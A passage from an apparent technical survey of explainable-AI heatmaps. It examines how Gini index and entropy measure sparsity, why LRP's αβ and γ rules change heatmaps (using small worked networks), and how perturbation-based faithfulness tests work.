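|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting values) | 0, 1, 3, 5 | | 0.47 | 1.35 |
| Robin Hood | Move 1 from a large value to a small one: 0, 2, 3, 4 | fall | 0.36 | 1.53 |
| Scaling | Double everything: 0, 2, 6, 10 | stay the same | 0.47 | 1.35 |
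| Rising Tide | Add 1 to everything: 1, 2, 4, 6 | fall | 0.33 | 1.74 |
| Cloning | Duplicate everything: 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 | stay the same | 0.47 | 2.35 |
| Bill Gates | Make the largest value much larger: 0, 1, 3, 20 | rise | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Babies | Add two zeros: 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5 | rise | 0.65 | 1.35 |

Of the 15 measures, only the Gini index meets all six criteria. The Hoyer measure, (√N − Σc/√Σc²) / (√N − 1), comes second, failing only Cloning. A count of values below a threshold meets only Babies, because it ignores how large the other values are. Hurley and Rickard tested Shannon entropies that met none of the criteria, but they did not build them from the shares p_i. The entropy of Bhatt and colleagues, which does use these shares, meets every criterion except Cloning and Babies. It fails Babies because adding zeros leaves it unchanged.

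The Cloning and Babies criteria both concern what happens to a measure when the number of values changes, so they don't matter when all the heatmaps have the same number of pixels. Hurley and Rickard note that the Hoyer measure is as good as the Gini index in that case. By the same reasoning, entropy is also as good as the Gini index.

Measures that meet the same criteria can rank the same heatmaps differently. The values (12, 1, 1, 1) have a Gini index of 0.55 and an entropy of 1.04 bits, while (1, 1, 0, 0) has a Gini index of 0.50 and an entropy of 1 bit. The first set is therefore sparser by the Gini index, but the second is sparser by entropy. The first has one dominant pixel and a faint background, while the second has two equal pixels and no background. The six criteria don't determine which kind of sparsity is better for a heatmap.

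Hurley and Rickard also assumed that the order of the values does not matter and that only their magnitudes count. Both assumptions are reasonable for signal coefficients. In a heatmap, however, the order of the values gives the positions of the pixels, and the sign separates evidence for the class from evidence against it.

### What the measures miss

The Gini index and entropy of a heatmap do not depend on where the high-scoring pixels are. If 100 pixels in a 100 × 100 heatmap have a score of 1 and the rest have 0, the Gini index is 0.99 and the entropy is 6.6 bits, whether the 100 pixels form a square on the object or are scattered at random over the picture. A person would see an object in the first heatmap and specks in the second. The size of the PNG file differs between the two, because PNG compression exploits similarities between neighbouring pixels and repeated patterns. However,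 file size also depends on the colour scale and the file format.

Noise also has a Gini index above zero. If every pixel receives a random score from a normal distribution, the Gini index of the absolute values is about 0.41, close to the 0.44 of the four-pixel example. For random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is about 0.33. A Gini index of 0.4 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the index of a meaningless heatmap of the same kind.

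The area of the evidence has a large effect, which follows from the Babies criterion. Suppose a fraction s of the pixels have nonzero scores, and the Gini index within that area is G_s. For the whole heatmap it is then

G = 1 − s · (1 − G_s)

If the evidence is spread evenly over an object, G_s is 0 and the index is 1 − s. An object that fills a tenth of the picture has an index of 0.90 and one that fills half has an index of 0.50, even if the network uses both in the same way. Adding a blank border of four pixels to the four-pixel heatmap raises its index from 0.44 to 0.72 and leaves its entropy at 1.41 bits.

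Images that are mostly black have the same effect, because methods that multiply by the pixel value give black pixels a score of zero if black is stored as zero. If 80 per cent of an image is black, the Gini index is then at least 0.80, whatever scores the other pixels get. Chalasani and colleagues saw this problem in MNIST, whose digits are surrounded by black, so they reported how much the index rose compared with an ordinarily trained network instead of relying on its absolute level.

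Raising a heatmap's resolution by replacing every pixel with four identical ones leaves the Gini index unchanged but adds 2 bits to the entropy. Lowering the resolution by adding up neighbouring pixels has a less predictable effect when some scores are negative. If the 4 and the −3 of the four-pixel heatmap are neighbours, merging the pixels in pairs gives (1, 1) and a Gini index of 0. If the 4 and the 1 are neighbours, the result is (5, −3) and an index of 0.13. This especially affects heatmaps with positive and negative spots side by side, such as those Nam and colleagues saw at β = 1.

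Colour channels raise the same problem inside each pixel. Suppose one pixel has channel scores of 3, −3 and 0, and another has 1, 0 and 1. Adding the channels with their signs gives totals of 0 and 2, and a Gini index of 0.50, the highest possible for two pixels. Adding their absolute values gives 6 and 2, and an index of 0.25, and reverses which pixel ranks as more important. Adding channels also evens out noise, so for uniform random scores the expected Gini index drops from 0.33 with one channel to 0.19 with three.

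Averaging heatmaps can also destroy sparsity. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two explanations, (−1, 0) and (0, 1), each of which has the minimum entropy of 0. Their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the maximum entropy for two features. The sparsity of an averaged heatmap is therefore not the same as the average sparsity of the individual heatmaps.

### Evidence spread over a whole scene

Sparsity measures assume that a simpler explanation uses fewer pixels. Klotz and colleagues argue that this assumption comes from photographs of objects. Satellite and aerial images often have no separate background, because a class such as forest or farmland can cover the whole image with the same repeated texture.

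Their main example is a satellite image of forest. They explained the class "forest" with LRP and with Occlusion, a method that slides a blank window over the image and records how far the class score falls at each position. The Occlusion heatmap highlighted the forest evenly and had a Gini index of 0.08. The LRP heatmap concentrated on a small area and scored 0.47. In their view, the Occlusion heatmap is accurate and easy to read, yet the index gives a higher score to a compact but misleading one. The low score follows from the formula above, which gives exactly 0.08 for a perfectly even heatmap that covers 92 per cent of an image.

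The example is convincing about the index but less so about the two heatmaps. Forest fills the image, but the network may still have relied on one part of it, and Klotz and colleagues observe that a small region sometimes holds all the information needed to recognise a class. Their Occlusion window was 50 pixels wide on images of 120 × 120 pixels, so each position covered about a sixth of the scene. A window that large produces a smooth heatmap even if the network uses only a few pixels, and the Gini index doesn't distinguish this blurring from evidence that was actually spread out.

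Ten evaluation metrics were also tested for reliability on three collections of satellite images, by adding noise to the images or to the network's weights. A reliable metric's value should barely change if the predicted class stays the same, and should change clearly if the noise alters the prediction. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, the Gini index scored 0.57 and entropy 0.63. The best metric, which measures how stable a heatmap is under small changes to the image, scored 0.79, and the worst scored 0.51. Both sparsity measures did poorly mainly because their values changed too little when the prediction changed.

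The two measures also ranked attribution methods differently. The table shows the results for BigEarthNet, a dataset of satellite images with ten spectral bands each. Klotz and colleagues report entropy on a reversed scale, so a higher score means a simpler heatmap in both columns.

| Method | Gini index | Entropy score (reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| LRP | 0.55 | 0.20 |
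| Grad-CAM | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Occlusion | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Random scores | 0.07 | 0.00 |

LIME switches regions of the image on and off and fits a simple linear model to the results. Apart from the random scores, Occlusion has the lowest Gini index but the best entropy score. Some of this disagreement may come from how the entropy was rescaled, but whether one method gives "simpler" heatmaps than another can depend on which of these two standard measures is used.

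### How recent papers use the Gini index

*Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem of noise by calculating how far each method improves on a random heatmap, in complexity and in several other properties. The networks it studies assign maps of global temperature to the right decade. LRP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did well on complexity, while the plain gradient and its smoothed versions did worse. With this baseline, a score of zero means that a method does no better than random. The baseline does not correct for the size of the evidence, however, because a correct heatmap will still improve less on a random one when the evidence is spread across the whole map than when it lies in a small area.

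Other papers treat a high Gini index as desirable in itself. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses it to check whether explanations of language models are equally easy to understand for sentences about women and about men. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues also count the words that score above a threshold and call that count "sparsity", so a sparser explanation has a lower "sparsity" and a higher Gini index. They define complexity as how easily users can understand an explanation, but they calculate both measures from the scores alone.

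*DocXEval* reports the fraction above a threshold, effective complexity, entropy and the Gini index, to avoid relying on a single formula. It combines the scores within each group of features before calculating these measures, so the results also depend on the choice of groups.

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses the Gini index as its only measure of sparsity. Its method looks for sets of pixels that jointly influence a classifier and gives each set a score. On ImageNet, the method's heatmaps had an average Gini index of 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the network, compared with 0.60 to 0.81 for Integrated Gradients.

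Much of that advantage comes from the method's design. H-Sets normally selects five sets of features per image, caps the number of features in each, and gives no score to anything outside them. When Mehrotra and colleagues raised the cap from 250 to 5,000 features on one network, the index fell from 0.99 to 0.85, while their measure of faithfulness changed only from 0.42 to 0.37. Users of such a method can therefore choose the heatmap's sparsity almost freely. H-Sets scores are also never negative, because the method takes the absolute value of each gradient, whereas Integrated Gradients produces both positive and negative scores. Setting negative scores to zero before computing the index would change the result for Integrated Gradients but not for H-Sets.

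## Why counting inhibition can make a heatmap sparser

Users of LRP noticed early that a higher β makes heatmaps look more concentrated. Binder and colleagues wrote in their 2016 paper on renormalisation layers that a value such as β = 1 "leads to sharper heatmaps", but did not explain why. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) also describes the β = 1 heatmaps as sharp.

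Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, trained a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and saw the heatmaps become sparser as β rose from 0 to 1. They suggested an explanation based on each neuron's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it. Receptive fields grow from layer to layer and overlap, so a neuron in a late layer responds to both diseased and healthy tissue. Healthy tissue inhibits the Alzheimer's score. When LRP traces this inhibition back, diseased tissue next to healthy tissue loses relevance because it lies inside the inhibited receptive fields, and fewer places stand out.

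Within a single neuron, raising β from 0 increases the total relevance of the excitatory inputs from 1 to 1 + β times the neuron's own relevance. A diseased pixel can therefore lose relevance only if negative relevance reaches it through another neuron. This can happen when the pixel excites one neuron and inhibits another. It then receives both positive and negative relevance, which offset each other when LRP adds them up.

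### A network with three pixels

The smallest useful example has three pixels, each with the value 1, and two hidden neurons without biases:

h1 = ReLU(2x1 + 2x2 − x3) = 3

h2 = ReLU(2x1 − x2 + 2x3) = 3

f = h1 + h2 = 6

Pixel 1 excites both neurons. Pixels 2 and 3 each excite one neuron and inhibit the other. The output has no inhibitory inputs, so it distributes its relevance of 6 in proportion to the contributions. Each hidden neuron receives 3, whatever the value of β.

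The αβ-rule then divides each neuron's 3 units. In h1, pixels 1 and 2 contribute equally to the excitation, so each receives half of (1 + β) · 3, and pixel 3 receives −β · 3. In h2, pixels 2 and 3 swap places. Adding the two neurons gives

R_1 = 3 + 3β

R_2 = R_3 = 1.5 · (1 + β) − 3β = 1.5 − 1.5β

| β | Relevance from h1 | Relevance from h2 | Heatmap | Gini index of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
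| 0 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 1.5, 0, 1.5 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 1/3 | 2, 2, −1 | 2, −1, 2 | 4, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.25, 2.25, −1.5 | 2.25, −1.5, 2.25 | 4.5, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 3, 3, −3 | 3, −3, 3 | 6, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4.5, 4.5, −6 | 4.5, −6, 4.5 | 9, −1.5, −1.5 | 0.42 |

At β = 1 the two amounts cancel exactly for pixels 2 and 3, and the Gini index reaches 0.67, the highest value possible with three pixels. Beyond β = 1 the inhibitory amounts are larger, so pixels 2 and 3 become negative, their absolute values grow again, and the index falls. The index equals 1/6 + β/2 up to β = 1 and 1/6 + 1/(2β) beyond it, so a very large β gives a heatmap about as spread out as β = 0 does.

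Between β = 0 and β = 1, the Gini index rises, and so must any other measure that meets the Robin Hood criterion in Hurley and Rickard's list. The scores in this range are all non-negative and add up to 6, so raising β only moves relevance from the two weaker pixels to the strongest one, which is the reverse of a Robin Hood change. The treatment of negative scores matters only above β = 1, where they first appear. Setting them to zero turns the heatmap at β = 2 into (9, 0, 0), and the index stays at 0.67.

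### What the pixels really contribute

This network is small enough to check directly by setting one pixel at a time to zero. Setting pixel 1 to zero leaves both hidden neurons at 1, so f falls from 6 to 2. Setting pixel 2 to zero lowers h1 to 1 but raises h2 to 4, so f falls to 5, and pixel 3 has the same effect by symmetry. The decreases in f are therefore 4, 1 and 1, the same values as in the heatmap at β = 1/3.

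The sparsest heatmap, at β = 1, gives pixels 2 and 3 no relevance, yet removing both lowers f by 2, a third of the score. The β = 0 heatmap overstates their effect, giving each 1.5 instead of 1. A pixel's effect can also depend on which other pixels are already missing. The effects averaged over every order of removal are 3.67, 1.17 and 1.17, which correspond to β = 0.22. This average therefore does not support β = 1 either.

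The value 1/3 comes from the neurons themselves. In each of them, inhibition amounts to 1 and the net input to 3. The basic rule gives the inhibitory inputs of neuron j a total of z_j⁻/z_j times its relevance, so for an active neuron it is the same as an αβ-rule with

β_j = |z_j⁻| / z_j

This inhibition ratio differs from neuron to neuron, while the αβ-rule uses one β for a whole layer. A fixed β therefore overstates inhibition in neurons with a lower ratio and understates it in neurons with a higher one. In *Playing the network backward*, Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026) connect the two kinds of method more generally by deriving both gradients and the whole αβ family from a two-player game on the network's graph.

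### When cancellation fails

If the network consists of h1 alone, nothing cancels. The score is 3, and the heatmap changes from (1.5, 1.5, 0) at β = 0 to (3, 3, −3) at β = 1. The Gini index of the absolute values falls from 0.33 to 0, because pixel 3, which was blank, now has a score of the same size as the other two. Its true effect is smaller than theirs, since removing it raises the score only from 3 to 4.

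Setting the negative score to zero would give (3, 3, 0), which is as sparse as the β = 0 heatmap. With a single neuron, the positive part of the heatmap is the β = 0 heatmap multiplied by 1 + β. A higher β can make the positive part sparser only if several neurons pass relevance to the same pixels.

A general formula for one layer covers both networks. Let E_i be the relevance that input i receives at β = 0, and let I_i be the amount it would receive if every neuron divided its relevance among its inhibitory inputs instead. If all the neurons above have positive relevance, then

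R_i = (1 + β) · E_i − β · I_i = E_i + β · (E_i − I_i)

An input gains relevance as β rises if it excites more than it inhibits in this sense, and loses relevance otherwise. For pixel 2 in the two-neuron network, E is 1.5 and I is 3, so its score reaches zero at β = 1 and is negative for larger β. If a pixel only excites, its score keeps growing as β rises. A pixel that only inhibits has a score of zero at β = 0 and a negative score for any larger β, so raising β from zero adds a nonzero score to the heatmap.

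Raising β therefore makes a heatmap sparser under three conditions. First, the receptive fields must overlap, and many pixels must receive relevance of opposite signs from different neurons. Second, most of these pixels must have low scores, because cancelling part of the highest scores would make the heatmap more even. Third, β must be moderate, because beyond E_i/(I_i − E_i) a pixel's score moves away from zero again. This value differs between pixels, so some scores will already be negative while others are still shrinking.

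### Diseased tissue beside healthy tissue

A pixel that inhibits nothing can also receive both positive and negative relevance, which is closer to the case Böhle and colleagues describe. Suppose pixel 1 lies inside a patch of diseased tissue, pixel 2 at its edge and pixel 3 in healthy tissue, all with the value 1. Neuron A covers the patch, so A = x1 + x2 = 2. Neuron B responds to healthy-looking tissue, but its receptive field overlaps the edge, so B = x2 + x3 = 2. The disease score is ReLU(4A − 2B) = 4.

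At β = 0, neuron A receives all 4 units and the heatmap is (2, 2, 0). At β = 1, A receives 8 and B receives −4. Neither has inhibitory inputs, so each divides its relevance evenly between its two pixels, and the heatmap becomes (4, 2, −2). The inner and edge pixels had equal relevance at β = 0, but the edge pixel now has half as much as the inner pixel because B passes negative relevance to it.

The absolute values have become less sparse, with a Gini index of 0.17 instead of 0.33, but the positive part alone has become sparser, at 0.44. Böhle and colleagues judged sparsity by eye from average heatmaps in which everything below a threshold is black. This display hides negative relevance, so a heatmap can look sparser when the full set of scores is not.

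They concluded that small diseased structures surrounded by healthy tissue might lose too much relevance at higher β. Early Alzheimer's disease can be very localised, so they preferred β = 0, which shows every positive contribution regardless of its surroundings. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for instance by comparing structures that affect the classifier's output equally, with and without healthy tissue nearby.

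Whether the loss is an error depends on the inhibition ratio. Here, removing the pixels one at a time changes the score by −4, −2 and +2, so the β = 1 heatmap is correct and the edge pixel does matter less than the inner one. If B's weight were −0.5 instead of −2, the score would be 7 and the pixels' true contributions would be 4, 3.5 and −0.5. The β = 1 heatmap would then be (7, 3.5, −3.5). It would give the edge pixel half the relevance of the inner one instead of seven eighths, so the concern of Böhle and colleagues would be justified.

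### Sharper and sparser

"Sharper" and "sparser" also describe different changes. Consider a row of pixels with equal values and a layer in which each neuron is excited by the pixel directly below it and inhibited equally by the two pixels next to that one. Many edge detectors have this kind of pattern. If R_p is the relevance of the neuron above pixel p, the pixel receives

R_p + β · (R_p − average of R_(p−1) and R_(p+1))

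Photo editors use the same operation to sharpen a picture, adding to each point part of the difference between it and its surroundings. The operation changes nothing where all the neurons have equal relevance, but where relevance has a peak, it raises the peak and lowers the relevance around it.

If five neurons have relevances of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0, the heatmap has the same values at β = 0. At β = 1, its values are −0.5, 1, 3, 1 and −0.5. The peak is now three times as high as its neighbours instead of twice. But the Gini index of the absolute values falls from 0.50 to 0.37, because the two outer pixels are no longer zero. Setting the negative scores to zero raises the index to 0.56. Binder and colleagues' remark about sharper heatmaps therefore does not by itself imply that the heatmaps are sparser.

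### What happens over many layers

Real networks repeat these steps layer after layer. At β = 0, every neuron divides its relevance into non-negative shares that add up to 1. Each layer can therefore only pass relevance on or spread it out, like a blur, and later layers can't undo the spreading. If each neuron has three excitatory inputs side by side, ten layers can spread one neuron's relevance over 21 pixels. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long chain of such steps loses almost all information about the class it started from.

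Montavon and colleagues advise users whose heatmaps are "too diffuse" to replace β = 0 with β = 1 in the hidden layers. The rule then also passes "counter-relevance" to each input in proportion to its inhibitory effect. Counter-relevance can narrow a spread-out region by cancelling relevance at its edges.

The same counter-relevance can also accumulate. Suppose the positive scores in one layer add up to P and the negative ones to −N. A positive score passes on 1 + β times its size as positive relevance and β times its size as negative relevance, and a negative score does the reverse. In the layer below, the sums are therefore at most

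P′ = (1 + β) · P + β · N

N′ = β · P + (1 + β) · N

With β = 1 and a starting relevance of 1, P and N are at most 2 and 1 after one layer, 5 and 4 after two, and 14 and 13 after three. After t layers, the positive sum P is at most ((1 + 2β)^t + 1)/2, or 29,525 for ten layers. These inequalities come from the proof in the 2025 paper by Binder and colleagues. Rounding up at each step gives the simpler bound stated earlier, 2^(t−1) · (1 + β)^t, which is 524,288 for ten layers.

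Neither number is typical. Even the smaller one could be reached only if no neuron in any layer received both positive and negative relevance, which overlapping receptive fields make impossible in practice. In the three-pixel network at β = 1, the two hidden neurons together send out +12 and −6, but after cancellation the pixels have +6 and no negative relevance. How much of the accumulated relevance survives depends on how much positive and negative relevance reaches the same neurons or pixels.

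An experiment in the same paper gives indirect evidence of how far real networks stay below the bound. Binder and colleagues added noise or colour changes to each of 1,000 ImageNet images, averaged the heatmaps of 25 to 100 altered copies, and measured the distance between two such averages. They reported ratios comparing each LRP setting with gradient methods on three networks. Dividing these ratios shows that the β = 1 averages differed from each other about 3 times as much as the β = 0 averages on EfficientNet-V2-S, 6 times as much on ResNet-50 and 7 times as much on Swin-V2-Tiny. For a plain stack of 50 layers, the bound on the range of scores grows by a factor of about 10^30 between β = 0 and β = 1. The experiment measured variation between heatmaps, not the size of the scores, but its results are hard to reconcile with growth near that limit.

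After the heatmaps were scaled to equal length, the β = 1 averages still differed a little more than twice as much. Larger scores alone therefore don't explain the difference, and the heatmap's pattern is also less stable when inhibition is counted. Montavon and colleagues similarly report that β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. In the supplement to the 2026 version of their paper, Binder and colleagues add that heatmaps become less faithful when β is too high.

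The bound does not depend on the network's weights, because the αβ-rule divides the contributions of each sign by their own sum. Doubling all the weights into a neuron, for example, leaves its shares unchanged. By contrast, the corresponding bound for gradients multiplies the sizes of the weights in every layer. Binder and colleagues compare the αβ-rule to gradient clipping, which limits how large gradients can become during training.

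### Why the basic rule gives noisy heatmaps

The basic rule also counts inhibition, and it gives exactly the right answer in the three-pixel network. In deep networks, however, its heatmaps are usually noisy instead of sparse. Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied the rule throughout VGG-16 to a picture of a dog and a cat. The heatmaps were overly complex and looked much the same for both animals, although the rule works well on shallower networks.

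One cause is that the inhibition ratio has no upper limit. A neuron whose inputs contribute 10 and −9.9 has an activation of 0.1 and a ratio of 99. If its relevance is also 0.1, the basic rule sends +10 to one input and −9.9 to the other. A neuron that hardly affects the class score can therefore add large positive and negative relevance to the heatmap. Relevance from other neurons can cancel these amounts only if it matches them closely at each pixel.

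In a deep network they often don't match. The basic rule in a ReLU network gives the same heatmap as gradient times input, so it inherits any irregularity in the gradient. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks with a single number as input and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, then computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

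The explanation lies in the paths through the network. The gradient is a sum over all paths whose neurons are active, and each path adds the product of its weights. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the neurons in each layer are active for any one input and a quarter are active for both of two inputs. Under a standard random choice of initial weights, the active half is just enough to keep the gradient's variance constant from layer to layer. The quarter that two inputs share carries over only half of their covariance. The correlation between their gradients therefore halves with each layer:

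correlation = 1/2^L

where L is the number of layers between the neuron in question and the output. At 10 layers the correlation is about 0.001, and at 16 layers about 0.000015. Residual networks, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, lose correlation much more slowly. With batch normalisation, which rescales the activations, it falls roughly as 1/√L.

The theorem applies to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. It also compares gradients for different inputs, whereas heatmap noise involves neighbouring pixels of one image. The effect could plausibly extend to neighbouring pixels, because they act through partly different sets of active neurons, but the theorem does not prove this. Kohlbrenner and colleagues nevertheless attribute the noise of the basic rule to shattered gradients.

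In the three-pixel network, cancellation consistently removes relevance from the same two pixels. If the signs and sizes of the relevance values are close to random, cancellation instead leaves a random remainder at every pixel, some positive and some negative. A heatmap of pure noise has a Gini index of about 0.41, so keeping negative relevance does not produce a very sparse heatmap in this case.

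For the neuron with contributions of 10 and −9.9, the ε-rule with ε = 0.1 halves both shares but leaves their ratio unchanged. Kohlbrenner and colleagues note that applying the ε-rule to a whole network gives heatmaps very similar to those from gradient times input.

### How the γ-rule reduces the noise

The γ-rule changes the ratio itself, because it strengthens only the positive contributions. A neuron's inhibitory inputs together receive −β_j times its relevance, where

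β_j = |z_j⁻| / (z_j + γ · z_j⁺)

For an active ReLU neuron, z_j is positive, and so β_j is always below 1/γ. The reduction is small in neurons with little inhibition and large in those whose inputs nearly cancel:

| Contributions | β_j at γ = 0 | β_j at γ = 0.25 | β_j at γ = 1 | β_j at γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 10 and −9.9 | 99 | 3.8 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

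At γ = 0.25, the first neuron keeps three quarters of its original ratio, while the second keeps about 4 per cent. A modest γ can remove most of the noise and keep some useful cancellation, but it also moves the heatmap towards the one for β = 0. In the three-pixel network, where the cancellation was accurate, this makes the heatmap somewhat less sparse. With γ = 1, the scores are 3.43, 1.29 and 1.29, and the Gini index is 0.24, compared with 0.33 for the basic rule.

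Nyiri and Gibaru recommend the γ-rule for the layers near the pixels, where the heatmap must be smoother because people will look at it, and either the γ-rule or the ε-rule for higher layers. Sarpong and Commey instead associate the γ-rule with the higher layers. Both teams agree that rules should vary by layer and report that such mixtures describe a model's behaviour better than any single rule.

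The limit of 1/γ holds only for neurons with a positive net input. Many newer networks replace the ReLU with smoother functions that let some negative values through, so LRP also assigns relevance to neurons whose net input is negative. If such a neuron has contributions of 10 and −19.9, the γ-rule at γ = 1 divides by 20 − 19.9 = 0.1, and the shares become very large even though the original sum, −9.9, is far from zero. Binder and colleagues' 2025 bound for the γ-rule therefore requires a γ large enough that, in each neuron with any excitatory input, the inhibition stays below √γ times the excitation. In their experiments even γ = 100 was often too small, and a few images had heatmap averages that differed widely.

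*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) describes a generalised γ-rule that avoids this problem by strengthening the contributions that have the same sign as the neuron's net input. For the neuron with contributions of 10 and −19.9, the rule at γ = 1 doubles the negative contribution to −39.8 and divides by 10 − 39.8 = −29.8. The negative contribution then receives 1.34 times the neuron's relevance, and the positive one receives −0.34 times.

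## What faithfulness means and how it is tested

The LRP rules produce very different heatmaps from the same class score, and neither sharpness nor the Gini index shows which heatmap is faithful to the network. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. In a faithful signed heatmap, the pixels with the highest scores raised the class score most, and the pixels with negative scores lowered it.

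### Plausibility, localisation and conservation

An explanation can convince people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this quality plausibility and argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check an explanation wouldn't need one. Comparing a heatmap with the evidence a person would have used doesn't test faithfulness either, since an explanation must also cover the model's mistakes.

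An explanation can improve users' performance without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which predictions to trust, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier made those predictions.

Faithfulness also differs from localisation, which is how much of a heatmap lies on the object. Samek and colleagues point out that a heatmap covering a whole handwritten 3 would not explain why the network chose 3 over 8 or 9, because the absence of strokes on the left also matters. For the smile classifier that relied on a watermark, a faithful heatmap has to mark the corner of the picture where the watermark appears.

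Conservation, as noted earlier, is only a weak constraint on a heatmap. Take the linear model

f = 3x1 + x2 − 2x3

with all inputs equal to 1. The score is 2 and the contributions are 3, 1 and −2. The heatmap (−2, 1, 3) also adds up to 2, but it ranks the pixels in exactly the wrong order.

Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A heatmap loses information because it simplifies the model, so a critic can always find an input where it fails. They consider it more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

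### The perturbation test

Samek and colleagues' perturbation test removes parts of the image in the order of their scores and watches the class score fall. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image into small regions and rank them by the heatmap, highest first.
2. Record the class score of the intact image.
3. Replace the top-ranked region with uninformative values and record the score again.
4. Do the same with the next region, leaving the earlier ones replaced, until L regions are gone.
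5. Repeat for many images and average the results.

The better the ranking, the faster the score should fall. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) expresses this in one number:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals. Samek and colleagues used regions of 9 × 9 pixels and stopped after 100 removals, or 15.7 per cent of the image. They removed each region by filling it with random values, because they considered a region highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score.

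Suppose we remove an input from the linear model by setting it to zero. Ranking by the signed scores removes x1, then x2, then x3, and the class score goes from 2 to −1, −2 and 0. The drops from the original score are 0, 3, 4 and 2, so the AOPC is 9/4 = 2.25. Ranking by absolute scores removes x3 second, so the class score goes from 2 to −1, 1 and 0, and the AOPC is 6/4 = 1.5. Discarding the signs before the test therefore lowers the AOPC of a correct heatmap.

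One can also remove the least relevant regions first. The class score should then stay high for as long as possible, so a low AOPC is good. With the signed scores, removing x3 first raises the class score from 2 to 4, and the AOPC is −0.25, compared with 0.5 for absolute scores. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* reports that the output of a real network for handwritten digits also rose when pixels with negative scores were removed.

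Setting the −2 to zero leaves the order of the three pixels unchanged, so both results stay the same. With several negative pixels, setting them all to zero removes the order among them, and the results can change. If the model has a fourth input with a weight of −1, the heatmap becomes (3, 1, 0, 0), which leaves x3 and x4 tied. In the least-relevant-first test, removing x3 first gives an AOPC of −1.2, and removing x4 first gives −1.0. In a photograph, the tie would also include all the pixels that have no effect. A test that removes the most relevant regions first and stops after 15.7 per cent of the image will usually not reach the negative pixels, so it can't show whether their scores are right.

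Many recent papers call the two directions deletion and insertion. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first and reports the area under the curve, where lower is better. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, and a higher area is better. With the same fill-in, restoring the top k pixels gives the same image as removing all the others, so an insertion curve is the least-relevant-first curve read backwards. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel state this equivalence formally in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), but note that researchers typically use different fill-ins, such as zeros for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion.

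### Sparsity does not affect a ranking

The heatmap (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has a Gini index of 0.20. Cubing every score gives (0.125, 0.027, 0.008), with an index of 0.49. The pixels stay in the same order, so every perturbation, deletion or insertion test gives the same result. A sparser heatmap can do better on these tests only if it also ranks the pixels differently.

Since the test depends only on the order of the pixels, a method can be optimised for it. Møller and colleagues trained a network to rank pixels. They chose a random number k, kept only the top k pixels and rewarded the ranking if the classifier's output stayed close to the original. Their method scored higher on average than the others they tried. But *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that a high insertion score shows only that the retained pixels are enough to produce the class score along one particular sequence of altered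 images. That paper also optimises the insertion curve directly, then examines the hidden layers to see what computation produces the score.

### Tests that use the size of the scores

A stricter test compares the scores with the size of the changes they should predict. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods* calls its version sensitivity-n. A heatmap satisfies it if, for every set S of n pixels,

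Σ_{i in S} R_i = f(x) − f(x with S removed)

If n is the total number of pixels, this is conservation, apart from the network's score for an empty image. If n is 1, each pixel's score must equal the effect of removing only that pixel.

No heatmap can satisfy the condition for every n in a network whose pixels interact. The three-pixel network of the previous section has a score of 6, and removing its pixels one at a time lowers the score by 4, 1 and 1. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires the heatmap (4, 1, 1). But removing pixels 1 and 2 together lowers the score by 4, while their heatmap values add up to 5, so the same heatmap fails for n = 2.

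Researchers therefore measure the correlation between the two sides of the equation. The paper's experiments used 100 random sets per image for each n, on about a thousand images per dataset. For every method tested, the correlation was close to 1 for at least some n. The paper concludes from this that images can contain negative evidence and that signed heatmaps can show it correctly. On Inception V3, a deep network for photographs, the gradient-based methods predicted the sign poorly.

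The faithfulness correlation of Bhatt and colleagues is the same calculation for one fixed n and any fill-in value. They warn that a sample of the possible sets may give an inaccurate estimate. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), for example, also uses only 100 random sets, each with 7,526 of the roughly 150,000 colour values in an image.

A correlation ignores the overall scale of the scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced it with the average squared error, which they call infidelity:

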